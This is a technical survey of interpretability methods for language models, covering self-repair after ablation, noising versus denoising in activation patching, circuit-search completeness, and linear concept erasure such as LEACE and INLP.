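### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

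Some self-repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final residual stream, because components that support the same answer tend to write in similar directions. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller scale S′ and enlarges everything that is left. If no other component changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

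If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and ablating the head reduces the stream's scale by about 2%, then S/S′ = 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, a self-repair of 0.19. A small rescaling matters because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's direct effect.

The last layer of a Pythia model isolates this mechanism because heads and MLP neurons in the same layer read the same input, so only LayerNorm comes after a last-layer head. For one such head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, replacing its output lowered the LayerNorm scale in 91% of cases when the replacement came from unrelated text, 99% when it was the head's average output, and 100% when it was zero. Setting another head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit,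 even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

For each token, Rushing and Nanda divided the repair due to LayerNorm by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30% across many layers. This is usually summarized as LayerNorm accounting for about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and later parts of the network restore 0.6, including 0.3 from LayerNorm, then LayerNorm restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair. Their paper describes the figure both ways. Without the limits, the averages were too extreme to interpret, and Rushing and Nanda advise against treating the 30% figure as precise.

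Rescaling multiplies all the contributions by the same factor, so it makes the model more confident in whichever answer is already ahead but can't restore information that only the head provided.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda found a second mechanism, which they call anti-erasure, in the last MLP layer. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output. Together they add 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though the head's direct effect was 1. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair even though nothing has replaced the head.

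One study ablated one late attention head in each of four models and ranked the neurons in the last MLP layer by how much each compensated for the loss. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The top neurons had often been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

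Rushing and Nanda don't give the share of the total repair that these neurons explain, and it is hard to estimate. Around 40% of the neurons in the layer noticeably change their contribution, many of them in opposite directions, so the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Picking the neuron that compensated most on each token also guarantees a large value. The neurons that compensate most differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

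### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also cause self-repair through copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. According to the summary in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), one head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of whatever token the model is currently predicting. If a researcher removes the heads that predict "Mary", this head has less to suppress, so the score of "Mary" falls by less than expected. Rushing and Nanda credit copy suppression with part of the backup behaviour in the name task.

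In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much repair comes from weaker copy suppression. They zeroed the outputs of heads that retrieve the right name, then split the repair between three sources: weaker copy suppression, changes in all the other heads and MLP layers, and the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

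They also ran the test from the toy example on six Pythia models. They removed retrieval heads that directly contributed about 0.8 logits, then held the responding heads at their normal outputs. The losses in the table are drops in the logit difference, so a negative loss means the model did better than before the ablation.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppression heads held |
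|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest recovered only about a third of it. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in OPT, another family of open models. But they used existing models and had only one at each size, so the differences between sizes may partly be chance. The result also concerns a single task, so it doesn't show that large models repair little in general. In factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla restored about 70% of what was lost.

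The holding test can mislead because another part may respond when one responding part is held, as seems to have happened in Pythia-1B. After the ablation, other heads raised their direct contributions by a total of 1.1 logits, nearly all of it from one head. When the researchers held that head at its normal output, the model still did slightly better than before the ablation, so the test didn't expose the damage. A loss of 0.815 appeared only when they also held the suppression heads. Those heads had hardly changed in the first experiment, so they seem to have made up the loss only once the backup head couldn't.

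In the three largest models, when both groups were held fixed, the loss was greater than the direct contribution removed. The retrieval heads must also have supported the answer indirectly, through later components, and the responses normally make up for some of that loss too.

### Counterweights in directions and neurons

Most of this work concerns heads and layers. Ahmad and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in single neurons and directions, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

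The experiment varied the core's signal in steps instead of deleting it. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in its claim. A dose of +1 leaves a core neuron at its normal value, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At each dose, the experiment measured how much a later direction supported the answer, using the direction's total effect and not just its direct effect on the logits.

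For 68 of the 81 later directions they tested, the contribution changed reliably with the dose, and roughly along a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose

The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 directions, so these directions worked against the answer more as the core's signal grew stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The lines predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the direction's range.

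They conclude that the counterweights oppose the core all the time and that removing the core only releases them, so self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. The straight line alone doesn't establish this, because the backup's output in the toy network also follows a straight line with a negative slope (b = x − m whenever m lies between 0 and x). The backup and a counterweight differ in the ordinary run, where b contributes nothing but a counterweight lowers the score of the right answer. Many of the directions they tested do lower it, which supports their account for those directions.

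This explanation seems too strong as an account of all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and picked directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also tested the name task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope. But a backup head would also have a negative slope.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition on a larger scale without ablating anything. Over about 100,000 tokens, they compared each layer's addition to the residual stream with the next layer's. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2. Unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. So each layer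 partly cancels what the previous one added, and their interventions showed that it cancels more when the previous layer adds more. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also reduces how much the next layer cancels.

They found no such pattern in GPT-2, even though it shows self-repair, so correction between whole layers can't be the general explanation. Individual heads and neurons in GPT-2 may still oppose each other.

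### Whether ablation creates the repair

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was a learned mechanism, but the LayerNorm result changed their minds. An ablation can put a network in a state that no input would produce, and training does not select for sensible behavior in such states. They suspect that many cases of self-repair are side effects of putting the network in these states. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or freezing LayerNorm during the test.

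If a core neuron has a value of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation sets it to 0 on both. On the dose scale, this is a dose of −3 on the true statement, which takes the neuron three times as far past the midpoint as the false statement would. On the false statement it is a dose of +3, which strengthens the signal that the researcher meant to delete.

But self-repair doesn't depend on such extreme changes. Wang and colleagues saw it when they replaced outputs with averages, and McGrath and colleagues saw it when they substituted outputs from other prompts. Ahmad and colleagues saw the response at doses between +1 and −1, where the neuron stays within its natural range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, though the two percentages have different denominators. Swapping one natural value for another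 is also less likely to shorten the residual stream than removing a head's output.

Unnatural states can also make a component look more important than it is. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that a replacement value may give later layers misleading information, an effect it calls spoofing. It instead replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Any extra damage from another replacement value then comes from spoofing. Because spoofing lowers the logit further, it makes measured self-repair too small, so unnatural states can bias the measurement in either direction.

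In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks from image classifiers by replacing each block's output with its average. As a control, they made a change of the same size with its coordinates shuffled, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with another kind of layer called Mamba, the two changes did almost the same damage. Most of the small loss from removing one block therefore did not depend on what that block had computed. But removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together, and far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks, so the blocks carried information that single ablations had missed.

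The same control would be worth running on self-repair in language models. If later heads respond just as strongly to a shuffled change of the same size, they are reacting to the disturbance rather than to the loss of what the earlier head computed.

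## Why noising and denoising give different readings

Setting one unit of the duplicate network to zero did not change the output, because the other unit still carried the input. The reverse experiment does detect the unit. When x = 0, the network outputs 0, but giving one unit the value it has when x = 1 raises the output to max(1, 0) = 1.

Both experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on the clean activation even though the rest of the network was intact. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the clean activation was enough to restore it even though the network's other activations came from the corrupted prompt.

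### AND, OR and addition

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a component C that takes two inputs, A and B. Suppose only C affects the output, and each input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| State of (A, B) | How it arises | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | noising A, or denoising B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | noising B, or denoising A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
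| (0, 0) | corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With AND, noising either input takes C from 1 to 0, so noising detects both. Denoising either input leaves C at 0 and detects neither. With OR, noising either input leaves C at 1, while denoising either one raises C from 0 to 1. With addition, each input changes C by 1 in both procedures. (Heimersheim and Nanda's text on the OR case twice has "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".)

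With two inputs, A and B, noising A creates the same state as denoising B. The measured effects differ because noising is compared with the clean run and denoising with the corrupted run. The denoising effect of A is the total change minus the noising effect of B, so restoring A is enough on its own exactly when noising B has no effect.

Whether a component counts as AND or OR also depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. An AND gate outputs 0 if any input is 0, so a researcher who treated the output 0 as the behaviour would describe the same component as an OR gate. In the name task, both orders of "Mary" and "John" are ordinary prompts, and neither is the obvious clean one.

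### Restoring a late component

Heimersheim and Nanda also invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of the clean run's earlier computation. A component can therefore pass the denoising test even if earlier components did most of the computation.

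A successful denoising patch therefore only has to cover a cross-section of the circuit, a set of parts that together carry everything the output needs. In the example, restoring the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. A researcher who instead noises every other path must also leave the path from the head to the neuron clean.

### What a greedy search misses

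Automated circuit searches mostly rely on noising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out what three common types of search recover from AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, their term for gates that add their inputs. These searches test edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

A greedy search called ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the activation on one edge with its corrupted value and deletes the edge permanently if the model's output probabilities change by less than a threshold. Suppose it reaches an OR gate and corrupts A first. C doesn't change, so the search deletes A. When it then corrupts B, C falls to 0, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept only A. A greedy search that uses denoising loses one input of an AND gate in the same way.

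Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all other edges intact, so it finds neither input of an OR gate. EdgePruning trains a mask over all edges and penalises large circuits, so it keeps only one OR input, and the mask's starting values determine which. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions in a one-layer transformer with two heads, built to behave as each type of gate.

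Faithfulness, the usual check for a circuit, doesn't reveal the missing OR input. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when the researcher corrupts everything outside it, and one input of an OR gate is enough for that. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure completeness. By their definition, a circuit is complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit both contain every ADDER input, but the faithful one contains every AND input and only one input per OR gate, while the complete one contains every OR input and only one input per AND gate.

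### Running both searches

To fix this, they search with both noising and denoising and compare the results. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. To get a single circuit, they combine the two effects or the two learned masks.

They tested this in GPT-2 Small on the name task, a task about choosing a later year, and grammatical agreement, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. In the name task with 1,000 edges, two noising circuits found by EdgePruning differed in about 90 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits did. The gap was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for EAP. Part of the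 EdgePruning gap may arise because the combined version averages two separately trained masks, which reduces random variation even without OR gates.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits. But completeness was the property noising was supposed to miss, so their theory predicts similar faithfulness.

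The labels also matched Wang and colleagues' findings about the heads. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, such as those that detect a repeated name and those that attend to the previous token, while OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same function. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later used such labels to choose which neurons to edit when making a model forget harmful material.

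The proportions of the three gates are less informative, because they depend on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each kind of edge, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and these are labeled AND. Chen and colleagues assume that the labels are most accurate when the circuits have equal numbers of edges.

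Noising and denoising can both miss the same part. Suppose C is 1 whenever at least two of its three inputs are 1, and that all three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising one input leaves the other two at 1, so C stays at 1. Denoising one input sets only that input to 1, so C stays at 0. Testing the inputs one at a time therefore detects none of them, although they alone determine C.

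### What the corrupted prompt tests

In the truth table, the corrupted prompt changes both inputs. If it changes only A, the corrupted state is (0, 1). With AND, noising A breaks the behaviour and denoising A restores it, so the two procedures agree. With OR, C is still 1 on the corrupted prompt, so there is no behaviour to restore.

In the name task, a researcher can replace the names but keep the grammar to test where the model represents the names themselves. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repetition, so it also tests the heads that detect a repeated name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration, because such changes show what each component tracks and make denoising more sensitive. To confirm a circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, then noising all the components outside it and checking that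 the behaviour persists.

Zero, mean and resample ablation also start from a clean run, so they test what the model needs and, like noising, miss the inputs of an OR gate. They replace an activation with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, respectively. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" as another name for noising, but the replacement can also come from unrelated text, as it did in Rushing and Nanda's work.

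Zeroing a component can also ruin the answer by removing information that both prompts share, which noising leaves intact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its signal differs between two prompts. The effect of removing it from the weights depends on its signal on one of those prompts, and neither quantity limits the other.

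An older form of denoising, causal tracing, creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the clean prompt's embeddings. Its results depend heavily on the amount of noise. If the noise is slightly weaker than in the original experiments, the model can still give the right answer, so there is nothing to restore.

### Interaction effects

The gates are extreme cases of something that can be measured on a continuous scale. For any component, the two procedures and the two ordinary runs give four outputs:

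denoising effect = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)
noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(noised)
interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

For input A in the truth table, the interaction is 1 with AND, −1 with OR and 0 with addition.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive these quantities from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Here, the cause is the change of prompt and the mediator is the patched component. In a transformer, the residual stream and the other heads always carry some of the change around the component. Denoising leaves these other paths in their corrupted state and measures the pure indirect effect. Noising leaves them in their clean state and measures the natural indirect effect, which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction.

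Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that noising studies have mixed the component's own effect with a hidden interaction. This conclusion depends partly on how the terms are defined. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, defined it as the quantity that denoising measures, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention. The pure effect also depends on the corrupted background, so it isn't the component's effect in isolation either.

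They also derive the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two runs, and let δ_B be the change in everything that bypasses it. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the states between the four runs. If the later layers were linear, H would be zero and the two procedures would agree. They also agree if the change of prompt doesn't affect the bypass. If the output is the product of two numbers and both go from 0 to 1, the formula gives an interaction of 1, as for an AND gate.

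Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 Small once by noising and once by denoising. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. In the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for the name task was 0.15.

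By contrast, the interaction was practically zero throughout 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from programs to test interpretability methods. A search method that uses only noising could therefore do well on those benchmarks and still miss important heads in a trained model.

### The two readings of the name task

The table gives the average effect of each selected head in logits over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with the head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names.

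| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | detects the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| 3.0 | detects the repeated name | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) |
| 10.7 | lowers the right name's score | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) |

The three heads that rank highest under denoising are the Name Movers. They look much less important under noising, partly because other heads compensate when one of them is disrupted. A researcher who relied on noising alone would conclude that the model does slightly better without head 9.6.

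Denoising, in turn, can miss heads that noising finds. An S-Inhibition head only signals which name to avoid, and the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so its signal cannot make the Name Movers copy "Mary". The nine heads that detect the repeated name depend on the same later steps. The known circuit has 26 heads, and denoising ranks only one of these nine in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine there.

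Choosing prompts on which the procedures agree doesn't solve the problem. A corrupted prompt that only swaps the names still contains a repeated name. With such a prompt, noising leaves four of the heads that detect the repetition, including head 5.5, outside the top 26.

The denoising effect also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit.

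### Noising two parts together

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a second quantity, the cross-interaction, for two parts noised in the same run:

effect of noising both = effect of noising A + effect of noising B + cross-interaction

In the truth table, the cross-interaction is −1 for AND, because noising a second input does no further damage, and 1 for OR, because noising does damage only when applied to both inputs.

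It was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a head that detects the repetition. This fits both an AND gate and a simple chain, in which one head acts only through the next. Denoising can distinguish the two because restoring the first head in a chain restores everything after it. The early heads had almost no denoising effect, so they aren't part of a simple chain.

Two consecutive MLP layers overlapped in a year-comparison task. Replacing the output of the first, an early layer, with its average over the corrupted prompts lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374 logits, and doing the same to the next layer lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.216. This excess is the cross-interaction, and it was similar, at 0.194, when the two layers were noised instead.

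Larger groups can interact more strongly. In the name task, noising the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled, so a single importance score for them would be misleading.

When a head works against the right answer, you can't identify a gate from the sign of an interaction. The S-Inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with head 10.7, as redundant parts would, but here the cause is that noising head 8.6 halves the harm head 10.7 does.

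### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed similar failures in theories of causation. In David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if the event would happen with the cause and wouldn't happen without it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers take this kind of test for granted and inherit its problems.

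If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, the breakage is overdetermined and doesn't depend on either stone. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes the term's standard use as covering causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to. In preemption, one stone breaks the window just before a second would have. The first stone caused the breakage, but the window would have broken without it.

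The duplicate network is a case of overdetermination, and the backup network is a case of preemption. Noising one unit fails to detect the cause in either network, but denoising distinguishes them. Denoising either unit restores the output in the duplicate network. In the backup network, only denoising the main unit does, because the backup unit is 0 on both the clean and the corrupted input. Neither procedure detects the backup unit when applied to one unit at a time.

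Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating backup heads as OR gates, which fits only those already active in the clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both kinds among the eight heads Wang and colleagues had called backups. Three, which behave like Name Movers, had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were noised. Head 11.2 had an effect of −0.36 under both procedures but helped the model by 0.24 once all three Name Movers were noised. Only an intervention on several heads together could reveal this change.

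Formal theories of causation handle preemption by also considering interventions that hold some other variables at their actual values. Researchers do the same when they remove the main unit while holding the backup at its normal value.

Mueller adds that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but doesn't survive because of the boulder. Likewise, a component can affect a second component that affects the output, yet have no measurable effect on the output itself.

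Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier study had traced this ability to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but the study's circuit contained nothing that fed into that feature. By measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the output, Mueller found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. This recovers the missing steps, but including every such local effect would make the circuit too large to interpret.

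### Whether the results justify "sufficient" and "necessary"

Researchers often report denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses these labels for its denoising and noising modes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that such terms can overstate what the experiment establishes. Patching a set of components shows that changing them shifts the output on average, which makes them one sufficient way to control the behaviour, though other components may work equally well. Necessity means that the output for a specific input would have been different without those components, and anyone claiming it must state what else stays fixed.

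The objection is right about the unqualified words. In the OR gate, noising each input separately suggests that neither is necessary, although C needs at least one of them. But researchers can meet much of the demand in a neural network, because they can rerun the same input with one part changed and everything else under their control. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* itself recommends testing in both directions as a practical step. Heimersheim and Nanda also use the narrower phrases "sufficient to restore" and "necessary to maintain", and limit their conclusions to the prompts tested.

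Sufficiency depends just as much on the state of the other components. In denoising, they run on the corrupted prompt and still supply whatever information the two prompts share, such as that a name comes next. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, instead tests sufficiency by setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero. A head that passes the denoising test could easily fail this one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a head can also fail the denoising test because its clean value doesn't fit the corrupted context.

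The reading also depends on the choice of output. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) calculates necessity and sufficiency from the score of a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations. It explicitly makes no causal claim about the tokens the model predicts, since a part can be necessary for the probe's score without being necessary for the model's prediction.

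## Erasing, adding and editing along a direction

Noising and denoising both copy values from a second run. A researcher can also intervene on a direction without a second run, by erasing the state's value along that direction, adding to that value, or editing a layer's weights so that the layer writes something new for certain inputs.

### One projection or many

Directional ablation replaces the state h with h − (v·h)v. Researchers use it to test whether a network relies on a concept, such as a word being a noun. Much of the concept can remain after ablation, even when v is the obvious choice, the direction of a probe that detects the concept.

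Suppose the state is h = (c + s, s), where c is the concept and s is another feature. The two are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A probe can read c perfectly, because h₁ − h₂ = c. Projecting out the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2, leaves (c/2 + s, c/2 + s), and a new linear classifier can still guess c correctly 75% of the time.

The average states of the two classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only in the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, s), which carries no information about c.

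| What the researcher removes | State afterwards | Accuracy of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (c + s, s) | 100% |
| the probe's direction | (c/2 + s, c/2 + s) | 75% |
| the difference between the class means | (0, s) | 50% |
| the concept, using LEACE | (s, s) | 50% |

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can recover a concept from the state if and only if every class has the same mean state. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. So when the means are equal, no linear classifier achieves a lower loss than the best one that gives every input the same prediction.

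With two classes, the means differ along a single line, so one projection can make them equal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already proposed this projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change to the state. In the example, it measures c along the probe's direction but subtracts it along the difference between the means, which leaves s intact in both coordinates.

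Before these methods, researchers mostly used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020). INLP trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe beats guessing. In the example, it takes two rounds and destroys s along with c. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE took out 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP took out 360 and a probe could still do better than guessing.

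### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed each property from the final layer's states and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
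|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The model started at 94% accuracy because it could see the words it was predicting. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, especially for grammatical words. In a version with the words hidden, the removal lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

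A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information from the final layer did not hurt performance. This result is fairly easy to interpret because only the step that turns states into word scores comes after the final layer, so no later layer could have compensated. Earlier layers may still use phrase boundaries, and removing this information did lower performance by 0.8 points when the words were hidden.

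The dependency result is much weaker than it looks. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 of them leaves almost nothing to predict from. When the words were hidden, the random control did exactly as much damage as the real removal. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that dependency information matters for word prediction, although by their own rule, a removal that does no more damage than the control is not evidence that BERT uses the information.

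The control also matches only the number of directions, not the size of the change. Random directions usually carry less of the state's variation than directions chosen by a probe, so part of the gap could come from the larger disturbance caused by the probe's directions. The MambaVision experiment included shuffled changes of equal size to detect this effect.

When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, whereas INLP did the most at layer 6. INLP removed 360 dimensions but their random control removed only 18, so the control couldn't show how much of INLP's damage came from removing so many dimensions. Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the damage from removing an equal number of random directions, had also found the largest effect at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in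 Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that INLP makes random changes to the representation and that mean projection and LEACE are more targeted.

A better erasure method doesn't show whether a direction affects behaviour if its effect is measured only in the network's internal states. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to remove one direction per concept at each of BERT's 12 layers. It counted a direction as relevant to behaviour if removing it brought closely matched pairs of sentences closer together in the state space. But removing a direction that separates two groups will do that whether or not any later computation uses the direction. The paper's tests on five tasks are more informative, and in 8 of 11 checks the effects were specific to the erased concept.

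### What erasure leaves behind

A later layer may be able to use information that a linear classifier can't. Suppose the value along some direction is always 0 for one class, and 1 or −1 with equal probability for the other. Both means are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but squaring the value separates the classes perfectly. MLP layers are nonlinear and could learn to compute a similar function.

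Even a linear classifier can retain some accuracy, because the theorem concerns convex losses and accuracy isn't one. If one class always has the value 0 and the other has 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, both classes again have a mean of 0. A threshold at ½ still classifies 87.5% of cases correctly when the classes are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about scores that rank pairs of examples.

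The same paper distinguishes equal means overall from equal means within each category of a task. For example, women's average state might be higher than men's among nurses and lower among surgeons, with the differences cancelling out across the whole population. An experiment in *LEACE* seems to show something like this. After Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer detect it. But a profession classifier refitted to the edited representations still recognised men's and women's professions at different rates. The typical gap within a profession was 0.158, down from 0.198 before erasure.

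Researchers have also tried to remove nonlinear information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the classes match in their whole distributions, not just their means. The concept became harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) uses a classifier to guide repeated small changes and restricts each change to directions in which natural states vary. They report the best results so far on nonlinear erasure, across 119 settings that include 13 language models. These tests can only cover the classifiers someone has tried, and *MUtE* (2026) still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, since a state could in principle encode a concept cryptographically.

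Information can also survive at other token positions. When Elazar and colleagues erased a property from BERT's middle layers, they left the special tokens that mark the ends of the text unchanged, and later attention heads can read from those tokens.

Later layers can also compute the concept again. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate. Removing it from a layer in the second half of the network lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The pattern reversed when the words were hidden. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers were then only 33 to 42% accurate, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common tag.

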